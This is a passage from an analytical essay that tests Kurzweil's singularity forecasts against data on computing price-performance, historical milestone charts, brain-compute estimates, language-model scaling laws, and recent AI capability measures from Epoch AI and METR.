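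The forecast was too high by a factor of 80, which amounts to being six years early, since the formula reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017. On a chart that covers 21 powers of ten, a factor of 80 takes up less than a tenth of the height, so an updated chart can still look as if the trend had continued. This is a respectable result for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but it is less impressive as support for a double exponential, as the next table shows. All four of its curves pass through Kurzweil's values for 1900 and 2000, and the power law also passes through his value for 1950.

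| Curve | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 1950 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 160 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Double exponential with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil's formula, with a floor of 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Power law | 1.2 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The actual figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ is about 25 times higher than the exponential gives and 80 times lower than Kurzweil's formula gives. Changing only the floor, a constant with no physical meaning, brings a double exponential much closer to the actual figure. The power law, which has its singularity in 2039, is too high by a factor of more than 100,000. Other power laws could fit the early record, and some curve less. But the data since 2000 are stronger evidence against this kind of trend with a singularity than against Kurzweil's formula.

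### Clock speed and price-performance

The trend in Kurzweil's chart continued after another well-known trend, Dennard scaling, failed. Under Dennard scaling, which held until about 2004, engineers could make transistors smaller without increasing the power used per unit of chip area, so new chips could run faster without overheating. After it broke down, processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that a graph in *The Singularity Is Near* used a 2002 industry forecast to extend the rise in clock speed to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short of the forecast.

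Kurzweil responded to such failures by arguing that price-performance matters more than any single property of a chip. The argument held in this case. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and Muehlhauser and Rieber found that instructions per second per dollar kept growing exponentially through 2014, when their data end. From 2000 to 2014, price-performance grew tenfold about every four years, a doubling time of about 1.2 years.

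Muehlhauser and Rieber did not accept Kurzweil's broader claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. The capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main memory, had quadrupled every three years for two decades. After 1998 it only doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The amount of memory per dollar also grew more slowly. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011, then stayed fairly flat. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought that Kurzweil and Tuomi had talked past each other because Kurzweil used "exponential" very loosely. In his reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil had compared the new computer with one from 1967 that cost several million dollars. The comparison shows enormous progress, but two machines aren't enough to show whether that progress was exponential.

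More recent measurements find that price-performance itself has slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched the release prices of CPUs with scores on standard tests, which measure either the time for a single task or the number of tasks a system completes in a given time. The latter, known as throughput, gives full credit for having several processors on a chip. For GPUs, they used peak calculation speeds. The table converts their results into the number of years in which price-performance doubles. (They print the rates as percentages, but these are changes in a base-10 logarithm, so a printed fall in cost of 8 per cent is really about 17 per cent.)

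| Hardware and test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, throughput with whole numbers | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| CPUs, throughput with decimals | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| CPUs, single task with whole numbers | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5, not clearly different from no progress |
| CPUs, single task with decimals | 1.9 | 3.6 | price-performance fell |
| GPUs | no data | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |
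| Kurzweil's formula, mid-period | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Kurzweil's formula fits CPU throughput very well up to 2005 and badly afterwards. The slowdown also appears in GPUs, so the move to parallel hardware reduced it but did not remove it. Part of the slowdown may be temporary. Coyle and Hampton mention the pandemic chip shortages and growing demand from AI, both of which raise prices without making the technology worse. Their CPU scores come mainly from high-end servers, not the cheapest machines, but AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017 and found a similar slowdown. Price-performance grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every three to five.

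The price-performance of AI chips has improved faster than that of CPUs, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reported that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's more recent *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is a doubling time of 1.7 years.

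Epoch AI measures price-performance in bit-operations. If this means that an 8-bit calculation counts as eight operations and a 16-bit one as sixteen, a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. But on Kurzweil's chart, halving the length of the numbers can double a chip's score. Shorter numbers are a real saving for neural networks that work equally well with them, but the saving is limited because no number can be shorter than one bit.

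So Kurzweil is right that computing can keep progressing after one trend in chips ends, but his preferred measure also depends on choices about what to count. Nordhaus compared two sets of office tests on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Price-performance doubled every 2.9 years on one set and every 1.8 years on the other. Prices also reflect competition. Epoch AI notes that most AI spending goes to Nvidia, whose high profit margins make its chips worse value than some specialised alternatives. A chip that calculates faster may also have to wait for data. In Epoch AI's earlier study, the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, but their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read and write data, doubled only about every four years.

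The best value that Epoch AI lists is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. At eight bit-operations per calculation, $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit calculations per second, about 1/110 of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2025. Reaching 10¹⁶ would take another four or five doublings. At 1.7 to 2.5 years per doubling, that would happen between about 2033 and 2036, at least a decade after the date Kurzweil gave.

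## Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones

The data on computing prices cover little more than a century, but Kurzweil also looked for acceleration in a much longer record, the turning points in the history of life and technology. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plots them on a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic and run from ten billion years down to ten.

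The chart's events run from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), mammals, primates and upright walking to agriculture, writing, printing, the telephone and the computer. The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web came only 14 years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration from biology to technology.

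An obvious objection is that Kurzweil picked events that fit the line. He replies in the book that the line does not depend on his selection, and prints a second chart that combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band around much the same line. A third chart shows "canonical milestones", which Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, obtained by merging similar events from different lists.

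### What a straight line means on these axes

The line has a slope of about 1, so the gap after an event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. The next table checks this for some of Modis's milestones, using the dates reprinted in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018). The first mammals and the last row have the most extreme fractions in the whole list.

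| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |
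| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Let T be the date from which the chart measures age, t the date of an event, and c the fixed fraction. The gap after the event is then c(T − t), and events arrive at a rate of roughly

1/(c(T − t))

This is hyperbolic growth, with a singularity at T. If c is a half, each event comes after half the remaining time has passed, as in Yudkowsky's sequence of doublings, and infinitely many events occur before T. The total number of events grows only as −log(T − t), the curve Moravec found for knowledge when computers do all the research.

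Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential or double exponential, but neither curve can produce this line. If milestones now come ten years apart, their rate doubles every ten years, as he estimates, and this doubling time halves every 57 years, as in his formula for computing prices, then the rate was never below about 1/300 of its present value. No gap could be longer than about 3,000 years, but the chart has gaps of up to two billion. Other constants would allow gaps of ten billion years, but they would also put a gap of about five billion years in AD 1000. A double exponential doesn't fit because it has a built-in timescale, while the line on the chart looks the same at every scale.

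Taken at face value, the chart implies the singularity that Kurzweil's equations exclude. It puts that singularity on the day he drew the chart, because he measured each milestone's age from the present.

### How memory can produce the line

Suppose that one notable event happens every year, with no acceleration, and that someone asked to list the important ones remembers those from 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 years ago. The gaps between them are 2, 6, 18 and 54 years, each exactly two thirds of the age of the older event. On Kurzweil's axes, the points fall exactly on a line of slope 1. The apparent acceleration comes entirely from remembering older events more sparsely. If the same person makes a list in the same way ten years later, the apparent singularity also moves ten years later.

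Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who drew up a similar series of shrinking intervals, warned in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that such a pattern might only reflect how people allocate memory to past events. Written history could have the same bias, since it usually gives the last century more pages than any century of the Bronze Age. Erosion and decay also destroy more of the older fossils and tools, so the physical record is thinner for earlier periods.

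The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen his early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's chart follows one line of descent, from reptiles and mammals through primates and apes to *Homo sapiens*, and leaves out insects and flowering plants. Each of the later groups is a branch of the one before, and people take more interest in small differences among their own recent ancestors than among early reptiles. A history of life that covered the house sparrow's ancestors in the same way would also show milestones coming faster as it approached the sparrow.

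On *Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, Kurzweil cites research papers for the dates of the oldest traces of life, the first mammals, early stone tools and many other events. These papers support the dates, but they can't show why these events belong on the list and others don't.

### How independent the lists are

The fifteen lists would be strong evidence if their compilers had worked independently and had no shared reason to favour recent events. The legend of Kurzweil's chart shows that two of the lists are Modis's own, from 2002 and 2003. Modis built his milestones largely from the other lists, so his are not independent evidence. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent another of the lists to Modis privately in December 2000, and may have written it for him.

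Modis's merging of events also makes the line straighter. He notes that his dates are generally averages over a cluster of events. One milestone, at 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, insects and reptiles, which span more than 200 million years. That is many times longer than all of human history, so he had to use much narrower clusters for recent times. If the clusters' widths are roughly proportional to their age, the gaps between them will be too, whatever the events are.

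The best case for independence comes from a list Kurzweil did not use. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time as Modis compiled his 27 milestones, and Korotayev reports that neither knew of the other's work. Their reference lists share no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 are Russian works and another nine are Russian translations. The two sets of milestones differ a lot, and Korotayev finds only one entry, the origin of life, to which both give roughly the same name and date.

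That rules out copying, but not a shared point of view. Panov and Modis both lived at the end of the twentieth century, set out to list the main steps from the first cells to their own society, and ended with events they had lived through. Two people who remember history in the same way would produce similar curves even if they used entirely different sources.

### Extending the line to the present

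The personal computer, the last event on Kurzweil's chart with a gap after it, was about 30 years old when the book appeared. In *The Singularity*, a blog post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) accused Kurzweil of cheating by stopping the chart there. Drum extended the line to the month before his post and found that inventions of the same importance should now arrive about a week apart.

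Kurzweil replied to Drum by email, and in his later answer to Kelly he called extending the chart into the future "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis of time before the present can't continue past the present, and he thinks the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. He requires a linear time axis for extending a trend, and on it he would plot, for example, how long the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use.

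He is right about the axis, but the difficulty remains because the line corresponds to an equation, which anyone can extend, or test with a later date T in place of the present to see whether the fit improves. Drum also found a problem that doesn't depend on the future. The gap after the personal computer was about half its age. By the same rule, the Web, then about 16 years old, should have had a successor within eight years, in the late 1990s, but Kurzweil's chart shows none.

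Kelly drew a more general conclusion in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had made the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that charts made when radio was invented or when cities first appeared would have pointed to those dates. In his view, the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. When he reposted the essay 20 years later, he added that the singularity will always seem about to happen.

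Kelly treats the trend as exponential, and he is right that no date on an exponential is special. But a hyperbola has a fixed T, which in 1800 would still have been far away. A hyperbola fitted only to the milestones on Modis's list up to the steam engine puts T at roughly 2080, with an error of about a century. Franklin would have got 1800 only by making a new list, with many events from the 1780s and 1790s that no longer seem important. He quite likely would have done that, in which case Kelly's conclusion holds because of how people choose events, not because of the axes.

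In the discussion of the repost, a reader objected that the rules of society could change without a special point appearing in any rate. Kelly agreed and said such a transition could come any day, long before the "singularity".

### The hyperbola that Panov and Korotayev fitted

Panov replaced the time to the next event with its inverse, the number of events per year. Korotayev, a researcher in Moscow who builds mathematical models of history, did the same with Modis's milestones and then looked for the T that gave the best fit. With y for the number of milestones per year and x for the number of years before T, he obtained

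y = 2.054/x^1.003, with T = 2029

The exponent is so close to 1 that Korotayev simplified the equation to y = 2.054/(2029 − t), which gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around AD 29. For Panov's list he found y = 1.886/x^1.01, with T = 2027. Both curves account for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithmic rates (R² = 0.999). The reprint, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev 2025), shows that an exponential has an R² of only 0.28. He concludes that Kurzweil misread his own chart, and that finding almost the same equation in two independent lists points to a real law of evolution.

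He is right on the first point. But an R² of 0.999 is much less impressive here than elsewhere, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the end of the list, so only old events can have long gaps. If we scatter 27 events at random along a logarithmic time axis covering nine powers of ten, a line of slope 1 will typically have an R² of about 0.97. Merging neighbouring events, as Modis did, removes the shortest gaps and brings the R² closer to 1.

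The similar constants are also less surprising than Korotayev suggests. Selection by memory would produce an exponent of 1. The constant of about 2 depends on how many milestones an author lists, and doubling the list's length over the same period would raise it to about 3.

The singularity date, T, depends almost entirely on the last few gaps between milestones. Moving T from 2000 to 2029 changes the age of anything older than 3,000 years by less than 1 per cent, and 20 of Modis's 27 milestones are older than that. Refitting the hyperbola with the exponent fixed at 1 shows how strongly T depends on the most recent gaps.

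| List | Method | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev's fit | 2029 |
| Modis | Exponent fixed at 1 | about 2027 |
| Modis, without the last milestone | Exponent fixed at 1 | about 2003 |
| Panov | Korotayev's fit | 2027 |
| Panov | Panov's own calculation | 2004 |

Removing the single milestone that covers the internet and the human genome moves the calculated singularity date by more than 20 years. Panov's own calculation used his whole list and found that each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67 on average. Its date differs from Korotayev's by about the same amount. The agreement between the 2027 and 2029 dates is therefore partly luck.

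Starting from Modis's last milestone, in about 1995, Korotayev's equation also predicts later ones in roughly 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. Someone who believed in the curve could match deep learning to the first and ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, to the second or third. A sceptic could say that neither is as important as agriculture, and the lists contain no rule for deciding which events count as milestones.

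### A turning point instead of an infinity

Korotayev does not expect anything to become infinite in 2029. His main reason is the history of world population, to which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola with almost the same T. In Korotayev's version, population in millions is 215,000/(2027 − t), which gives 3.8 billion for 1970, close to the true figure, but 31 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion people. Population growth left the curve about half a century before the curve's singularity and has been slowing since.

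He thinks that the pace of history as a whole has done the same. In his view, T lies near an inflection point, after which change continues but no longer accelerates. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko had already used a similar series to date the end of acceleration to 1981, and Panov studied the slowdown of science and technology after finding his date of 2004.

Korotayev's comparison with population is the most useful part of his argument because it offers a mechanism. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. He cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution in human history and the next. If the pace of innovation is proportional to the number of people, each interval should be shorter than the last by the same factor, which is close to Panov's 2.67. But population growth can't explain the 11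 of the 27 milestones on Modis's list that came before humans existed.

### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis read his own milestones differently from Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalls that he kept his distance from the singularity movement because it sounded unscientific to him. He adds that the BBC programme *Horizon* then found his publications "too speculative". He expects change to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest halfway up and flattens afterwards. Korotayev places Modis's peak rate of change around 2000, and Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* places it around 1990.

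The two readings of the list give different dates for the next milestones. In an update after 20 years, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and he thinks it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. (The trend he calls exponential is exponential in the number of milestones. Its intervals of seven and three years roughly halve each time, so in calendar time it is another hyperbola, with a singularity soon after 2020.)

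The missing milestones are evidence against that particular hyperbola, though Modis himself judged whether any had appeared. They are weaker evidence for a logistic curve, because a steady rate of one milestone every 40 or 50 years would also have produced none by 2018.

His general argument for S-curves also has a gap. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that an S-curve at 13 per cent of its ceiling differs by 15 per cent from the matching exponential. He adds that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its potential. From this and historical examples, he expects at most about 14-fold further growth after an exponential trend begins to transform society. But the early part of an S-curve reveals almost nothing about its ceiling, and the one-tenth threshold is only a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's figures show a 37-fold rise in Nvidia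 chips' performance per dollar from 2016 to 2025, which already exceeds his limit.

His forecast for the internet also failed. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. He allowed for later growth once poorer countries had built the infrastructure, but by 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online. Modis is right that growth must level off eventually, but his method of estimating when has been unreliable.

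### What survives selection

Some acceleration remains even after allowing generously for our better memory of recent events. Early humans made similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and archaeologists are unlikely to have overlooked a period in the Old Stone Age with as many inventions as the nineteenth century. World population also grew faster and faster from antiquity until the 1960s, and population estimates don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. The chart therefore supports Kurzweil's most modest claim, that technology has changed faster in recent centuries than in the distant past.

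The chart can't show how the rate increased. A slope of 1 could come from a true hyperbola, from thinner recall of older times, or from both. Modis and Panov wrote their lists at nearly the same date, so those lists can't separate these explanations, but lists from other centuries could. If historians in 1800 and 1900 had chosen milestones by similar standards, thinner recall would put the singularity extrapolated from each list near the date of that list, while a real hyperbola would put all the singularities near the same year.

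## From cheaper computing to more capable AI

Kurzweil based his dates for human-level AI and the singularity on the price of computing, not on his milestones. This method requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and a reason to expect that programmers will know how to use that much computing once they can afford it.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals along the optic nerve, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and renews them about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

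10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The step from the retina to the brain is the least certain. Moravec's paper lists 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of the volume-based estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and later switched to volume because neurons tend to be much larger in the brain than in the retina. Both methods assume efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. Even the volume-based estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he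 thought was probably too few to simulate one.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the close match between the two players supported the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and one thirtieth is just the ratio of the two computing figures. Better software has also reduced the computing needed for top-level chess. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

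Kurzweil's figures are higher. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. For a simulation that includes the important behaviour of every neuron and connection, he multiplies

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

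| Estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020–2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | $1,000 of computing | about 2031, by his formula |

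Under Kurzweil's formula for computing prices, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by less than nine years. At the doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years found in Epoch AI's data on AI chips, the same error moves it by 17 to 25 years, so the uncertainty about the brain matters more than he thought.

Moravec's hardware forecast has done better than Kurzweil's. The Google chip that fell short of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 80 passes Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴, if 8-bit multiplications count as instructions. Moravec also allowed more time than Kurzweil for the work beyond hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after he expected such machines to become cheap.

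Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity also depends on an assumption about how much computing power it requires. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he calculated that a trillion dollars a year would buy at least 10²⁶ calculations per second in the early 2030s, equal to ten billion human brains. He thought this would not be enough, and chose the mid-2040s because a year's production of computers would then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason why a billionfold advantage would transform society but equality would not.

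### Whether software follows hardware

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research in the 1970s, thought that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. He joked that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec disagreed because his computer could not process even simple stereo vision in real time.

By 1998 Moravec had better evidence. A robot with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track complex patches of grey, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. The best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully handcrafted, but those at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parameters that learning from examples set them better than programmers could. He saw the same shift in programs that read print, handwriting and speech. If he was right, faster hardware supplies part of the missing software by making learning practical.

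Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, and called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument down into three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as having a good scan. Allen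 and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too, so they thought none of the routes would succeed by 2045.

Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's basic design can't contain more information than the human genome, which holds only about 50 million bytes after compression. He argued that most of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. He also cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

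The genome argument limits the length of description the design requires, but not the time researchers will take to find one, because even a short program can be very hard to discover. The planning example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, though only for a problem that people already knew how to state and solve. AI Impacts found Allen's side hard to evaluate for a similar reason: it described progress as slow and irregular without measuring the speed or how much work remained.

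AI researchers had debated the same point a few years earlier. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), Ben Goertzel rejected McDermott's objections to a singularity through self-improving AI, but considered brain emulation just one of the plausible routes. He described another in which AI systems unlike humans would first learn in virtual worlds.

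Today's leading systems, large language models, came from neither route. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, and their developers did not first need a detailed theory of the brain. That counts against Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from, and more heavily against Allen and Greaves, because they expected the complexity brake to slow this route too. Moravec's account, in which learning takes over from handcraft as computers get faster, fits best.

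Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has also held up fairly well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor calls for a harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

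The software objection was still right that hardware alone would not determine when AI arrived. The Japanese K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Moravec expected owners to keep such expensive machines for scientific calculations, so AI would have to wait until its researchers could afford the same power. Missing software and unaffordable hardware both fit the delay, because researchers gained better methods and cheaper hardware together over the following decade.

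The brain estimates also leave out the computation needed for learning. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or about 200 times as many. Moravec roughly anticipated this when he imagined that central computers with 1,000 times a robot's power would do the training and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. The date when hardware matches the brain's computing power is therefore a poor guide to when developers can train a system to use it.

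### What more computing buys

In Moravec's robots, each new ability took about ten times as much computing power as the last. If each ability is an equal step in capability, then capability grows as the logarithm of computing power, as Kurzweil thought it did in chess.

Kurzweil's speech recognition example can support either view. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he recalled that $5,000 in 1985 bought software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which needed three hours of training and couldn't handle continuous speech. By 2001, $50 bought a vocabulary of 100,000 words. He meant this as evidence of rapid progress in software, and vocabulary per dollar had risen 10,000-fold. But most of the added words are rare. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the 1,000 most common words account for about 62 per cent of the speech that all 100,000 cover,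 so the hundredfold larger vocabulary covers only about 1.6 times as much speech.

Rescher's law gives first-rate scientific findings the same logarithmic form, so exponentially growing investment produces them only at a steady rate.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tested the idea in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, using data on computing and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field, and steady gains in performance required exponential increases in computing. Because programs improved as machines got faster, this kind of correlation can't fully separate the two effects.

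For language models, researchers have measured the returns more precisely. They usually measure the loss, which is the model's average surprise at each successive piece of text. Surprise here is the same logarithm that Moravec used in his measure of computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls approximately as C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used for training, if developers divide it well between model size and data.

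Suppose a developer wants to cut the loss by 10 per cent. The new amount of computing C₂ must satisfy

(C₂/C₁)^(−0.05) = 0.9, so C₂/C₁ = (1/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8.2

Each further 10 per cent cut in the loss multiplies the computing needed by 8.2. Four such cuts reduce the loss by about a third and take about 4,600 times as much computing. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

Later work changed the constants. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included a floor that the loss can't go below because text is partly unpredictable. In its formula, halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much computing. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got constants that imply about 50 times as much.

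The loss is an average of logarithms, so the seemingly slow progress in these numbers can correspond to large changes in the probability of a whole text. A reduction of 0.01 per token (a word or part of one) adds up to 10 over a text of 1,000 tokens, which means that the model assigns the actual text a probability e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high as before. The scaling law doesn't determine whether the reduction in loss or the increase in probability better represents an improvement in intelligence.

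Developers have since added other ways to use computing, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers or training it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The returns from these methods also look logarithmic. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a gain requiring 100 times as much computing for reasoning would require about 10,000 times as much for trial-and-error training.

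### The same progress on two scales

Chess ratings show how far the choice of scale affects such findings. In the Elo system, each player has a rating R, which corresponds to a strength of

s = 10^(R/400)

Leaving draws aside, the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and each additional 120 points doubles the odds.

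If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year against opponents of fixed strength, its odds of winning double every 2.4 years and grow a thousandfold in 24 years. Ord notes that when papers contrast linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, the difference may come from the scales used rather than the rates of progress.

The choice of scale also affects what counts as a diminishing return. Suppose every doubling of computing adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. The rating then grows as the logarithm of computing, as Thompson and colleagues would describe it. But 60 points multiply the odds by about 1.41, so strength measured by the odds follows a power law, growing as the square root of computing. A useful scale for studying feedback would measure how much faster AI research goes, which neither chess ratings nor language-model losses do.

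### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. It assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between the two. The method resembles Elo chess ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents, so a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the odds of success.

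In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, it reports 14 points a year since September 2024. So growth on the index sped up and then held steady. If the rate had risen by another 90 per cent in the following two years, it would now be about 28 points a year.

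A single change in the rate of improvement can look like steady acceleration, as with computing prices around 1945. Among four well-known OpenAI models, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The average gains between them, about 9.5, 11.5 and 16 points a year, seem to show continuous acceleration. But each gain depends on just two models, while the fitted trend uses many more.

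### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes skilled people. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days for all models since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. These figures are evidence against growth at one constant exponential rate. But the periods overlap, so the fast recent growth shortens all three estimates, and one change of pace around 2024 could explain the pattern. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80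 per cent success, and Anthropic gives roughly four months. Both use different data from METR's, and the Institute also uses a different success rate, so they don't show that growth has slowed.

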